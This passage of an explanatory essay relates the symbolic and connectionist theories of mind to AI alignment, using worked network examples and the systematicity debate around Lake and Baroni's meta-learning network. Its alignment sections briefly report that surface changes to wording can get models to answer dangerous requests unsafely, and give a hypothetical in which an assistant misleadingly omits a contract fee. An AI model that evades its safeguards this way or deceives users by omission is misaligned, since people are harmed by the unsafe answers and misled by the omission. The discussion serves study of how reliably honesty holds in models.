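# Symbolic and connectionist accounts of mind, and what they mean for AI alignment

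## What the two accounts of mind say

Symbolic and connectionist accounts are two views of how thinking works, in people and in machines. On the symbolic account, thinking is manipulating structured symbols according to rules, much as one works through a logical proof line by line. A symbol here is a discrete token that stands for something and combines with other tokens by rules that depend only on its form. On the connectionist account, thinking is the activity of many simple units joined in a network, and the system's knowledge lies in the strengths of the connections, which it learns. Both views have led to working machines, and the chatbots that most people now call "AI" come from the connectionist tradition.

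### One inference, done two ways

Anyone who accepts that dogs chase cats should accept that someone chases cats (letting "someone" cover dogs). A symbolic program can store the premise as an expression with a fixed layout, CHASE(DOGS, CATS), where the first place belongs to the chaser and the second to the chased. It also holds a rule:

From R(a, b), derive: there is an x such that R(x, b).

R, a and b are variables, placeholders that can take any value. The program matches the rule's first half against the premise, which sets R to CHASE, a to DOGS and b to CATS. It copies those values into the second half and writes a new expression: there is an x such that CHASE(x, CATS). The procedure doesn't depend on what a dog is. The same rule handles ADMIRE(BISHOPS, TRAMS), and the derivation leaves a record that a person can check.

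Now the network. Give it four input units, each standing for a noun in a position: dogs as chaser, cats as chaser, dogs as chased, cats as chased. The number a unit takes on while the network processes an input is its activation, so "dogs chase cats" becomes a list of numbers, or vector: (1, 0, 0, 1). A single output unit stands for "someone chases cats". Each input unit connects to it with a certain strength, its weight. The network multiplies each activation by its weight, adds the products to get a sum z, and squeezes z into the range from 0 to 1:

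output = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The weights start at the arbitrary values 0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. For "dogs chase cats", z = 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, which gives an output of 0.62, a weak yes, when the correct answer is 1.

Gradient descent is the standard way to improve the weights. One works out, for every weight, how a small change in it would alter a measure of error, and then moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. With the usual measure (the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer) the calculus comes out simply here:

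change in weight = learning rate × (target − output) × input activation

With a learning rate of 1, each of the two weights whose input was on rises by 0.38, and the other two don't change. The output for the same sentence is now 0.78.

But the step also did some harm. The weight from "dogs as chaser" rose exactly as much as the weight from "cats as chased", although who does the chasing has no bearing on the conclusion. For "dogs chase dogs" the output has gone from 0.57 to 0.66, which is the wrong way. The cure is more data. A second step, on "dogs chase dogs" with a target of 0, gives the last column:

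| Weight from | Start | After "dogs chase cats" | After "dogs chase dogs" |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs as chaser | 0.20 | 0.58 | −0.09 |
| cats as chaser | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| dogs as chased | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.56 |
| cats as chased | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Both chaser weights are now close to zero, as they should be. The network behaves as if it were following a rule, though nobody wrote one. Its output falls on the correct side of one half for all four possible sentences, including two it never saw in training.

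The network can draw this conclusion only about cats. To conclude that someone chases birds, it would need another output unit and new training, while the program needs only one new word. The example also makes the network look more capable than it is, because a person chose input units that already distinguish the chaser from the chased. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn turned this kind of gap into the best-known objection to connectionism. They argued that anyone who can think that dogs chase cats can also think that cats chase dogs, and that symbols explain why. Practical networks also have hidden layers of units between input and output, and an algorithm called backpropagation carries the error calculation back through those layers to every weight.

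### What each side committed itself to

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, stated the symbolic account precisely in their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1975). They define a physical symbol system as a machine that produces an evolving collection of symbol structures. Its symbols are physical patterns that occur as parts of larger structures, called expressions, and the machine has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. The system can interpret an expression if the expression designates a process that the system can carry out, as a computer does when it runs a stored program.

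The physical symbol system hypothesis is that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". Sufficiency means that any large enough system of this kind can be organised further in a way that makes it generally intelligent. Necessity is the bolder claim that any generally intelligent system will prove, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. Newell and Simon considered the hypothesis empirical, like the germ theory of disease, and granted that it could be false. They also meant more than that a computer can carry out any computation someone can specify. A neural network usually runs as a program on a digital computer, but that alone does not confirm the hypothesis, which concerns how the intelligent system itself works. Testing the hypothesis on a capable network therefore requires examining the network's internal workings.

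The connectionists of the 1980s called their programme parallel distributed processing, or PDP. McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton open *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, the first chapter of the programme's 1986 manifesto, with the example of a hand reaching past a coffee cup for a small knob. The position of the cup, the shape of the knob and the build of the arm all constrain the movement at once, and the hand ends up upside down. A machine that takes constraints one at a time slows down with every constraint added, whereas people get faster when they have more constraints to use. McClelland and his colleagues therefore propose that the mind works through many simple units that excite and inhibit one another simultaneously.

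The connectionist account differs most from the symbolic one in its view of knowledge. A PDP network stores knowledge in connection strengths that re-create the right pattern of activity when part of it appears, rather than as copies of facts to look up. McClelland and colleagues illustrate this with four units for the sight of an object and four for its smell. The association between a rose's appearance and its smell is spread across sixteen connections, each with a weight of 0.25 or −0.25, which produce the smell pattern from the visual one. If one of the four visual activations is set to zero, every smell unit still has the right sign but is more weakly activated. When each weight for a second association, the sight and smell of steak, is added to the corresponding weight for the rose, the same sixteen connections can serve both associations, provided that the two visual patterns are uncorrelated.

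On the connectionist view, a network learns by adjusting its connections through simple mechanisms that use information available at each connection. The aim is a network that acts "as though it knew the rules" while containing none. The main demonstration was a network that learned English past tenses from pairs of verb forms. After training on enough verbs, it added "-ed" to verbs it had not seen before. It also began to regularise irregular verbs that it had previously got right, as children do. The question of whether a network has a rule or only behaves as if it did arises again with every later and larger network.

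### From logic programs to language models

McCulloch and Pitts proved in 1943 that networks of idealised neurons can compute any logical function, and Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958 learned to classify patterns (Millière, 2024, *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning*). Chomsky then argued against statistical models of language, Minsky and Papert argued against neural models, and the field turned to symbolic methods. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) dates the dominance of these methods from about 1965 to the early 1990s. Programmers wrote theorem provers and logic languages such as Prolog, in which the user states facts and rules and the machine derives what follows. The expert systems of the 1980s encoded specialists' knowledge as if-then rules.

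Backpropagation revived neural networks in the same decade by making hidden layers trainable. From the mid-2000s, larger datasets, faster hardware and better training techniques allowed much deeper networks, an approach that people began to call deep learning. In 2017, researchers designed the transformer, the architecture behind today's chatbots, for machine translation, but it soon worked well for nearly everything. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. By 2019, such models were good enough that a user could describe a task in ordinary words instead of needing an engineer to train a special-purpose classifier. Large models now have hundreds of billions or trillions of weights.

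### Three questions that people run together

Much of the disagreement between the symbolic and connectionist camps comes from treating an answer to one of three questions as an answer to another. The questions are how human minds work, how engineers should build a capable machine, and what goes on inside a particular machine that already exists.

Language models settle a good deal about engineering, but for psychology they mostly remove an old argument that the human mind uses symbols. That argument rested on behaviour, since people combine ideas freely, produce endless new sentences and learn from few examples. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) argues that networks now do comparable things, so such behaviour no longer shows that the mind is symbolic. It hardly shows that the mind is not symbolic either, because these networks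 learned from language and program code, which symbolic systems generated, and they needed trillions of words where a child needs perhaps 10 million to 100 million. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) presents evidence that symbolic structure can arise in networks that were not built with any, but accepts that learning from as little data as a child does may require a built-in leaning towards symbols. That evidence comes from examining the networks' internals, which is the only way to answer the last of the questions, because two machines can give the same answers by quite different means.

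*Looking back, looking ahead* (Goel, 2021) calls the labels "symbolic" and "connectionist" misleading. In Goel's view, the symbolic school cares about knowledge and its use in reasoning, while the connectionist school cares about learning associations from large amounts of data with little prior knowledge. Each side then attacks a caricature of the other, such as one learning algorithm or the rule format of old expert systems. They can even disagree about the same image-recognition network, where connectionists see learning from scratch and symbolicists see prior knowledge that the engineers put into the design.

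Goel is right about the research programmes. Inside a machine, though, the form of the representations also matters, and whether they are symbols or patterns of activation is a separate question from whether they were written or learned. McClelland and colleagues first set the weights of their rose network by hand, and a network trained only on examples might come to contain something that works like a symbol.

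Minsky, whose criticism had helped to discredit early neural networks, thought by 1990 that choosing between the symbolic and connectionist approaches was a mistake. In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, Minsky (1990) faults symbolic systems for breaking on exceptions and for having no way to represent loose, approximate links between ideas. He also faults the networks of the day, which could recognise patterns but could not parse a sentence, search a tree of possibilities or reason towards a goal. Asked which approach is best, he replies, "That is simply a wrong question." He argues that a mind needs several kinds of representation and a way to switch between them when one fails. His criticism of networks has dated, since they now write fluent program code. His case for combining the approaches looks stronger than it did, because language models regularly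 call on calculators, databases and other ordinary programs, which is the simplest way to combine networks with explicit symbols.

Connectionists' aims have changed too. *A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism* (Guest and Martin, 2025) dates the change to about 2010. Classical connectionists built networks to find out what their theories implied, and the paper quotes McClelland's warning that a good fit to the data never makes a model the true explanation. Modern connectionists tend to make prediction the goal, and some equate understanding a phenomenon with predicting it. By that standard, a network that no one can interpret might still count as an explanation of the brain. Commercial language models, by contrast, are engineering products, whose makers want them to work and need not care whether they resemble a mind.

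### How a language model produces text

Given the opening "So long and thanks for", the model first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up an index number for each. It then replaces each index with an embedding, a vector of perhaps 768 or 1,024 numbers learned in training. Tokens that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors, so "sweet" lies near "honey" and far from "soup".

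The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention moves information between tokens. From every token's current vector the layer computes three new ones, by multiplying it with learned tables of weights: a query q, a key k and a value v. The share of attention that token i gives to token j grows with the match between i's query and j's key:

share(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / (the sum of the same expression over all the tokens that i can draw on)

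Here d is the length of a key, and in a left-to-right model token i can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. The layer multiplies each value vector by its share, sums the results, and adds the total to token i's vector. In an example from lecture slides at Rose-Hulman (2024), an American engineering college, the word "it" draws heavily on "animal", the thing it refers to. Another step transforms each token's vector separately, and the next layer begins.

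In the four-unit network, a person had to label chaser and chased in advance. A transformer has to work out such relations from the words and their order, which it does mainly through attention. Here connectionism has borrowed from the symbolic approach. Griffiths and colleagues observe that attention resembles the way a symbolic computer addresses its memory, with information in one place directing the machine to another.

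After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A sampling procedure picks one token, the model appends it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the procedure picks a special end marker. The weights stay fixed throughout, and only the activations change from one conversation to the next.

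### An assistant that must not deceive

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its designers and users intend. One such intention is that an assistant must not deceive its user.

In a symbolic program, a rule against lying can be a line of text: if the assistant's stored beliefs include NOT(p), block ASSERT(assistant, user, p). The program checks each statement against the rule before answering. Anyone can read the rule, and a careful reader will notice that it allows true statements chosen to mislead. The programmer can add another rule to block those.

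A language model acquires the same requirement as a disposition, through training. It is first trained to predict enormous amounts of text, then trained on instructions paired with good responses. In the next stage, which Jurafsky and Martin call preference alignment, the training data pair a better reply with a worse one. In one of their examples, a parent who wants to go to the cinema asks the assistant to chat with a daughter at home while pretending to be the parent. The preferred reply declines to "behave so dishonestly" and suggests a babysitter, while the rejected one cheerfully asks for the girl's name. Training makes the first kind of reply more probable and the second less probable through small changes to the weights, like those in the table above. A language model has billions of weights, however, and no single one is the rule against deception.

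The problem with "dogs as chaser" can recur at this scale. The preferred reply is honest, but it is also a refusal, an apology and a piece of childcare advice, and a single pair of replies isn't enough to determine which of these features made it preferred. Many varied pairs narrow the possibilities, but the pairs are not always good. In another of the textbook's examples, the preferred reply wrongly states that Americans call all processed food in bottles "smoothies".

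Developers can also write "do not deceive the user" in plain English in the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the user's input. Although this looks just like the programmer's rule, the model receives it as a few more tokens, and the trained weights determine how far it constrains the next token.

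## The argument from systematicity and its tests

In the small network that learned to conclude "someone chases cats", the input units for dogs as chaser and dogs as chased were unconnected, and deleting one would have left the other working as before. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected to this kind of design in 1988. A network might encode the thought that John loves the girl as a set of features, including "John-agent" and "the-girl-patient", and have no features for the thought that the girl loves John. They argued that no person can think the first thought without being able to think the second.

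Such a network lacks systematicity, the property that the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think its structural variants. Researchers have argued for nearly four decades about whether networks can have this property, and since 2023 much of the argument has focused on one small transformer and a made-up language.

### The argument of 1988

Fodor and Pylyshyn shared an assumption with their opponents, namely that minds contain representations, internal states that stand for things in the world. They disagreed about whether those states have parts that a rule can rearrange. Their argument runs as follows:

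1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. Symbolic systems are systematic by default, because they make both thoughts out of the same parts.
3. Networks are not systematic by default. One can wire a network that represents both thoughts, but one can just as easily wire a network that represents only one of them.
4. So the mind is a symbolic system at the level where its states represent the world. Networks can at best describe how the brain implements that system.

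To show that language is systematic, Fodor and Pylyshyn compare a native speaker with someone who has memorised a phrase book. The memoriser can learn to say "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" without knowing how to say "Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat", because one can learn any line of a phrase book without the rest. Native speakers have gaps like this in their vocabulary (plenty of people know "cat" but not "deciduous conifer"), but not in their grammar. If English allows sentences made of a noun phrase, a verb and another noun phrase, anyone who has mastered that pattern can understand both "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John". Understanding a sentence presumably involves having the thought it expresses, so people who understand both sentences can think both thoughts.

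Fodor and Pylyshyn suspected that animals are systematic too. An animal without systematicity might learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle but be unable to learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger. They conceded that the question was empirical, but expected such animals to be rare.

An older argument for mental symbols starts from productivity, the ability in principle to understand infinitely many sentences. Connectionists could reject this premise. Rumelhart and McClelland denied that unlimited nesting is essential to human thought, pointing to sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which hardly anyone can follow. The argument from systematicity reaches the same conclusion without assuming an infinite capacity. It needs only the weaker premise that nobody has what Fodor and Pylyshyn call a punctate mind, one that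 can think, say, seventy-four unrelated thoughts and no others.

A network can implement a symbolic machine, just as transistors can, and Fodor and Pylyshyn had no objection to connectionism as a theory of how neurons might do so. McLaughlin's *Systematicity redux* (2009) presents the result as a dilemma for connectionists. They have no adequate theory of the mind's architecture if they cannot explain systematicity. But if they explain it by having the network implement a language of thought, meaning a system of mental symbols with a grammar, they have no alternative to the symbolic account.

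### Why good behaviour is not an explanation

A network can implement a symbolic machine, so showing that some network behaves systematically does not refute the argument. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, explain why with a language of four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A creature that stored all four in a table would make no mistakes, and for so small a language a table is probably the most efficient way to store them. Suppose that every such creature has all four sentences, and that none has only three. The table doesn't explain this, because a table of three sentences would work just as well. If the creatures instead form sentences by combining two terms with one relation, it follows that they have all four.

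Researchers can also misjudge what produces a behaviour. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, cite experiments in which animals had to match pairs of items by whether the two members were the same or different. Some animals did well by responding to how much variety the set contained, without grasping the relation. Vegner and colleagues therefore distinguish systematic behaviour from systematic representations, and note that Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim was about representations. Success on a test that allows no shortcut is evidence of systematic representations, but only examining the network's internal states can confirm them. If researchers found systematic behaviour without systematic representations, connectionism would have met the challenge outright.

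Paul Smolensky, a connectionist, replied that Fodor and Pylyshyn had misjudged what the states of a network can contain. A network can use an operation called the tensor product to combine a vector for an item with a vector for its role. The resulting pattern has constituents, though of a different kind from symbols placed side by side. The vector for John is then the same whether he is the lover or the loved, which avoids the problem of the two unrelated dog units. As Goodale and Mascarenhas observe, Smolensky nevertheless accepted that systematicity follows almost automatically from symbols but takes considerable ingenuity to achieve in a network. His reply also faces the other half of McLaughlin's dilemma, since a critic can describe his network as symbols implemented in vectors, although the choice of description may not matter to an engineer.

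Kenneth Aizawa objected that symbols alone don't guarantee systematicity, any more than connections do. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs his objection with a machine whose alphabet is John, Mary, Jane, loves, hates and fears. Its program lets it write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane", but not the same sentences with the names swapped. The machine is compositional, because it makes its sentences out of meaningful parts. Yet it can represent John loving Mary and can't represent Mary loving John. Allowing sentences within sentences doesn't help, because a grammar can still generate some members of a given set and leave out others.

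Aizawa took his standard of explanation from astronomy. Mercury and Venus never appear on the opposite side of the sky from the Sun. Ptolemy, who placed the Earth at the centre, could accommodate this only by adding an assumption that tied the two planets' motions to the Sun's, and his basic scheme would have fit the opposite assumption equally well. In Copernicus's system, the fact follows from the layout itself. By that standard, a symbolic theorist who adds the assumption that the grammar has no gaps has not explained systematicity, and neither has a connectionist who adds the assumption that the weights happen to be systematic.

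Hadley's *Explaining Systematicity* answered that many accepted scientific explanations would fail Aizawa's test. Goodale and Mascarenhas defend symbols more specifically. They argue that a grammar with gaps is possible but more complicated than one without, because its designer has to sort the terms into classes and restrict each class to certain positions. Aizawa himself, in *Some theoretical and empirical background to Fodor's systematicity arguments* (2020), treats these arguments as inferences to the best explanation, in which the better explanation is the simpler and less ad hoc one. On that reading, the 1988 argument still holds in a weaker form. Symbols make systematicity easy to obtain, whereas networks have to acquire it, and experiments are needed to find out whether they can do so reliably.

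### Measuring systematicity in people and networks

Fodor and Pylyshyn supported their premise about human thought with examples, and some critics replied that people are less systematic than the examples suggest. People do fail on heavily nested sentences, and Griffiths and colleagues note that people's knowledge of the world interferes when they judge whether an argument is logically valid. Fodor and Pylyshyn's answer to such cases was that more time, or pencil and paper, often improves a person's performance, which suggests that the limit is in memory and attention rather than in the underlying ability. The psychological data in *Systematicity*, a paper that compares people with networks, strongly support the claim that people generalise by structure alone. Two widely used types of network did not generalise to the same degree, though networks based on tensor products did.

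Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, put people and a modern network through the same test. They invented a language in which strings of made-up words stand for rows of coloured discs. Four of the words each name a colour, and three others act on their neighbours:

| Words | Discs |
|---|---|
| dax | red |
| wif | green |
| lug | blue |
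| dax fep | red, red, red |
| wif blicket dax | green, red, green |
| dax kiki lug | blue, red |
| wif blicket dax kiki lug | blue, green, red, green |

"Fep" repeats the colour before it three times. "Blicket" puts the colour before it on both sides of the colour after it. "Kiki" swaps the strings to its left and right, which can be longer than one word. The held-out colour word, "zup", appears in the examples only on its own. A learner who has worked out what "fep" does should easily interpret "zup fep".

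Twenty-five people studied 14 examples, which stayed on the screen, and answered 10 queries. They were largely but not perfectly systematic. Their answers were exactly right in 80.7% of cases, and in 72.5% of cases where the answer was longer than any in the examples. Guessing would get a two-disc answer right 2.8% of the time. In about a quarter of the errors, people gave one disc per word, as if every word named a colour.

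The network was a transformer with about 1.4 million weights, tiny by current standards. Lake and Baroni trained it on 100,000 puzzles, each with its own randomly generated language. They call the method meta-learning for compositionality, since the network practises learning new languages instead of learning a single one. Each input contained a puzzle's examples and a query. The weights stayed fixed during the test, so the network had to learn the new language from the examples in its input, much as a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt.

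In the best training run, the network's top answer was right for every query. When Lake and Baroni sampled from its outputs, it was right 82.4% of the time, close to the 80.7% that people scored. This match is less impressive because they had mixed human-like mistakes into the training targets at about the rate people make them.

The gain from practice is more impressive. In one part of SCAN, a standard benchmark for translating commands into actions, the training data contain "jump" only on its own, and the test combines it with other words. A transformer with ordinary training got 99% of those commands wrong, while the same architecture with meta-learning got 0.2% wrong. But even with meta-learning, the error rate was 100% on SCAN commands that call for longer outputs than those in training, and on three kinds of unfamiliar sentence structure in another benchmark. Lake and Baroni claimed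 to have met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, but acknowledged that a network trained this way can solve new puzzles only if they resemble the practice puzzles.

Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that a network could behave systematically. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues point out in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) that the evidence against their argument would be a training method that reliably produces compositional abilities. Several groups have therefore tested how reliable the network is.

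### Retesting the network

Woydt and colleagues examined the 200 puzzles that Lake and Baroni had set aside for validation. If one ignores which word goes with which rule, 179 of them use a combination of rules that had already appeared in the training puzzles. The network could score well on such puzzles by remembering the combinations and filling in new words. On the hardest of the 200, it got only 41% of its answers right. It kept confusing the word for "twice" with the word for "thrice", although the examples included several clear uses of "thrice".

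Goodale and Mascarenhas kept the language and the examples from the human test and changed only the query. They used a version of the network that Lake and Baroni had trained without the human-like mistakes, so such mistakes can't explain the results. For each of 100 randomly generated queries, they tried every way of assigning words to colours. The network answered 51 queries correctly under every assignment, 24 under only some and 25 under none.

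One of the failures came from changing a single word. In the vocabulary above, the network could handle "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep", which Lake and Baroni had tested. When "dax" replaced the first word, the network gave the right answer (three discs of zup's colour, then red, zup's colour and red again) for only 46% of the assignments. Its success rate also varied with the colour of the held-out word, from 16% for yellow to 62% for green, though the choice of colour doesn't affect the rules.

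Goodale and Mascarenhas consulted Lake, who suggested shuffling the examples in case their fixed order was causing the errors. Shuffling raised the success rate to 64% overall and to 41% for yellow. Some of the remaining errors fit another way of bracketing the query, and counting those as correct brings the figure to 86%. About one answer in seven still fits no reading of the query. The improvement also counts against the network, because the order of the examples, like the colours, should not affect the answer.

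Goodale and Mascarenhas also changed the meaning of "thrice" to other numbers. The network could learn to repeat an item between two and eight times, though less reliably towards eight. It failed at nine, and also at one, where the word has no effect. For these two rules it couldn't even reproduce answers given in the examples. The limits match the training puzzles, in which every such rule gave between two and eight discs, so Lake and Baroni had in effect predicted the failure. Goodale and Mascarenhas found another failure that is harder to excuse. They trained a new network on puzzles that left out rules of length four, and it could not reliably learn to repeat an item four times, although it had practised with shorter and longer rules.

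Lake and Baroni do not appear to have published a reply. The obvious reply is that nobody has tested people on the new queries, and that people also made mistakes on the old ones. Goodale and Mascarenhas accept that the human data are missing and think the method's proponents should collect them. Still, it is hard to imagine a person who can learn to repeat a disc three or five times but not four.

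In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) looked for failures within the range that the network had practised, so the defence that a test was too unfamiliar has less force against their results. Their retrained copy of the network answered 95.2% of the standard validation queries correctly. They then gave it puzzles with two function words, one that swaps its neighbours and one that joins them in their existing order. The examples showed the two words combined in both orders, and the network reproduced every example correctly.

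The network made no mistakes on queries that used the swapping word three times, but it was never right on queries of the same length with the pattern swap, join, swap in puzzles where the swapping rule had priority. Willkomm and colleagues then split these queries into an inner and an outer part and posed each separately. The network got both parts right 98.8% of the time. When given the whole query, it usually gave the answer that would have been correct if all three words had meant "swap".

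Another of their comparisons suggests why. When a puzzle combined familiar halves of rules in a new way, the network got 95% of the queries right. When a puzzle instead changed one property of a rule's form, such as how many items the function word acts on, accuracy was usually far lower, even though the examples showed the rule just as often. Willkomm and colleagues conclude that the network recombines structures it has practised and does not extract the rules. They did not test people on these puzzles, so they leave open whether people would make the same mistakes. But the failures are enough to reject the claim that this kind of practice reliably produces systematicity.

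### What carries over to large models

Lake is also one of Griffiths's four co-authors. They base their broader claim, that networks now do much of what people do, on judging both by the same empirical standards. A language model can write a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes, a combination unlikely to have occurred in its training text. Even with GPT-2, a 2019 model, about 67% of generated sentences had a grammatical structure that appeared in no training sentence. Griffiths and colleagues still see a gap in compositionality between networks and people, but think it is smaller than ever.

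On their account, symbols describe the problem that a mind has to solve, while networks describe how the mind solves it. This distinction comes from David Marr's levels of analysis. Arithmetic, for example, determines the correct total of a bill but not how a person works it out. Similarly, a grammar could define what counts as understanding a sentence, while the brain approximates that grammar with something more like a network.

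The two camps differ most over what needs explaining. Griffiths and colleagues argue that people are imperfectly systematic, and that a learner with enough exposure to language, mathematics and other symbolic material can become so too. Goodale and Mascarenhas want a theory of the mind to explain why no human mind is punctate, able to think that John loves Mary but not that Mary loves John. Practice could explain this if every child got enough of the right kind. Lake and Baroni suggest that children may hone their skills through practice, but they concede that training on thousands of artificial grammars is not a plausible model of how children learn.

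Results on a network with 1.4 million weights can't establish what a model with hundreds of billions can do, though size may not be the main reason. When Willkomm and colleagues doubled the width of their network, accuracy rose by only about two percentage points. The training data matters more. The small network was trained only on outputs of up to eight discs, so it is unsurprising that it stops at eight. A language model's training text contains repetition, nesting and reversed roles in a huge variety of contexts.

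The small network also has to answer in one go, so it cannot work out the inner part of a query, write down the result and then apply the outer part to it. Current language models can do this in a scratchpad, the reasoning they write out before an answer. Since the small network almost always got the individual parts of the chained queries right, a scratchpad might have prevented most of its failures on those queries. Woydt and colleagues also see promise in models that repeatedly check and correct the rules they have inferred. Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that text on a scratchpad is a structure of symbols, so a network that needs one to be systematic supports their side.

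Direct evidence from large models is mixed, and some of it is dated. GPT-4 scored 58% on Lake and Baroni's task in 2023. Eponon and colleagues cite a study in which models specialised in mathematics could solve competition problems but failed when they had to chain two school-level ones. Willkomm and colleagues cite sharp drops in accuracy after experimenters altered the symbols in mathematical problems. Newer systems have since produced long proofs that computers checked line by line, and such proofs are hard to produce without combining steps correctly. But a system that can make many attempts and keep whatever passes the checker can succeed even if it is unreliable on any single attempt, so these successes do not establish systematicity.

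The small network still has one advantage as a test case, because experimenters know all of its training data and can tell a new combination from a familiar one. Nobody can do this with confidence for a model trained on much of the internet. An informative next test would give frontier models Willkomm and colleagues' chained queries in a newly invented vocabulary, once with written reasoning and once without.

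### One rule in many forms

Systematicity matters for alignment because developers state or demonstrate a requirement in a limited number of forms and need it to hold in all the others. The symbolic program's rule against lying achieves this with the variable p, which can stand for any statement the program can express. Gaps are still possible, as Aizawa's machine shows, but a reader can find them in the program's text.

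A language model may learn from examples not to pose as a parent when texting a daughter. If the model is systematic, it will also refuse when a daughter asks it to text her parent while posing as her. Nothing in the architecture guarantees this. Eponon and colleagues compare training from human feedback to Ptolemy's extra assumption, because the training produces good behaviour that the underlying design does not require. The same training would teach a model to deceive if raters preferred deceptive answers.

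Griffiths and colleagues are optimistic about language models, but they report that capital letters, misspellings and changes of tone can lead a model to respond unsafely to dangerous requests, even though these changes leave the structure of the request intact. They call this behaviour "more piecemeal than systematic". Willkomm and colleagues' chained queries suggest a failure that would be harder to notice, in which a model handles each of two instructions properly but mishandles the combination. For example, an assistant might refuse to tell a user falsely that a contract has no cancellation fee, and might recognise a misleading omission when asked about one, yet leave the fee out when a company's system prompt tells it to summarise only the benefits.

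The 179 familiar puzzles illustrate a risk in testing for this. An honesty test that changes the names and topics but keeps the same kind of request may mostly measure how well the model has learned that kind of request. A more demanding test would reverse who deceives whom and combine instructions that the model already handles correctly one at a time.

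## Symbolic structure inside trained networks

A network that can tell "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats" must represent the two sentences differently. Adding word vectors is the simplest way to combine them, but the sum reflects only which words are present, not who chases whom. For example, if the vector for "cats" is (1, 2) and the vector for "dogs" is (3, 1), they add up to (4, 3) in either order, and including the vector for "chase" changes both sums by the same amount.

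Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. A network, whether a brain or a program, needs a way to record which item occupies which position in a structure. The item, such as "cats", is the filler, and the position, such as subject, is its role. Each filler-role pair could have its own vector, much as each noun in each position had its own input in the four-unit network, but the number of pairs grows quickly with the vocabulary.

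The problem also affects research on language models. Many methods in this research assume the linear representation hypothesis, which treats a vector inside a network as a sum of vectors for separate concepts. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) points out that adding the vectors for each number gives the same result for the sequence 2, 1, 7 as for 2, 7, 1, although even a small network can learn to reverse such sequences correctly.

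### Binding by multiplication

Smolensky's tensor product representation, on which he drew in his reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn, gives each role a vector of its own. Let subject be (1, 0) and object be (1, 1). To bind a filler to a role, one multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector. The result is a grid called the outer product, written with the sign ⊗. For cats as subject, the top row is (1 × 1, 1 × 0) and the bottom row is (2 × 1, 2 × 0). The code for a sentence is the sum of its grids:

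| | cats chase dogs | dogs chase cats |
|---|---|---|
| Subject's grid | (1, 0) over (2, 0) | (3, 0) over (1, 0) |
| Object's grid | (3, 3) over (1, 1) | (1, 1) over (2, 2) |
| Sum | (4, 3) over (3, 1) | (4, 1) over (3, 2) |

The sums differ only in their right-hand columns, which distinguish the sentences. Both left-hand columns are (4, 3), the plain sum of the two words.

Recovering a filler from the sum is called unbinding. To find the subject, one needs a vector u whose product with the subject role is 1 and whose product with the object role is 0. Here u = (1, −1) works, since 1 × 1 + 0 × (−1) = 1 and 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. Multiplying each row of the first sum by u gives 4 − 3 = 1 and 3 − 1 = 2, which is (1, 2), or cats. The second sum gives 4 − 1 = 3 and 3 − 2 = 1, which is dogs. In general, if u matches role j and cancels all the others,

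(sum of fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) u = sum of fᵢ (rᵢ · u) = fⱼ

where fᵢ is a filler and rᵢ its role. Such a vector exists for every role as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. Role vectors with two numbers leave room for only two roles of this kind, so a code that included the verb would need longer ones.

A real network stores vectors of some fixed length, not grids, so the general form adds two more ingredients:

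encoding = W(sum of fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

W is a table of weights that turns the grid into a vector of the required length, and b is a fixed offset. W can stretch, rotate and mix the numbers until no single number means anything to a human reader, but replacing "cats" with "dogs" as the subject still adds the same vector to the encoding, whatever the rest of the sentence contains.

If the equation holds, the vector for 2 1 7, minus the vector for 3 1 0, plus the vector for 3 5 0, should equal the vector for 2 5 7. Zhang and McCoy trained small networks to copy or reverse sequences of numbers and found that this kind of arithmetic picked out the right sequence 99.2% of the time.

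### Replacing an encoder with an equation

Smolensky proposed tensor products as a way to design networks. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos, Linzen and Smolensky test whether ordinary networks develop them through training alone.

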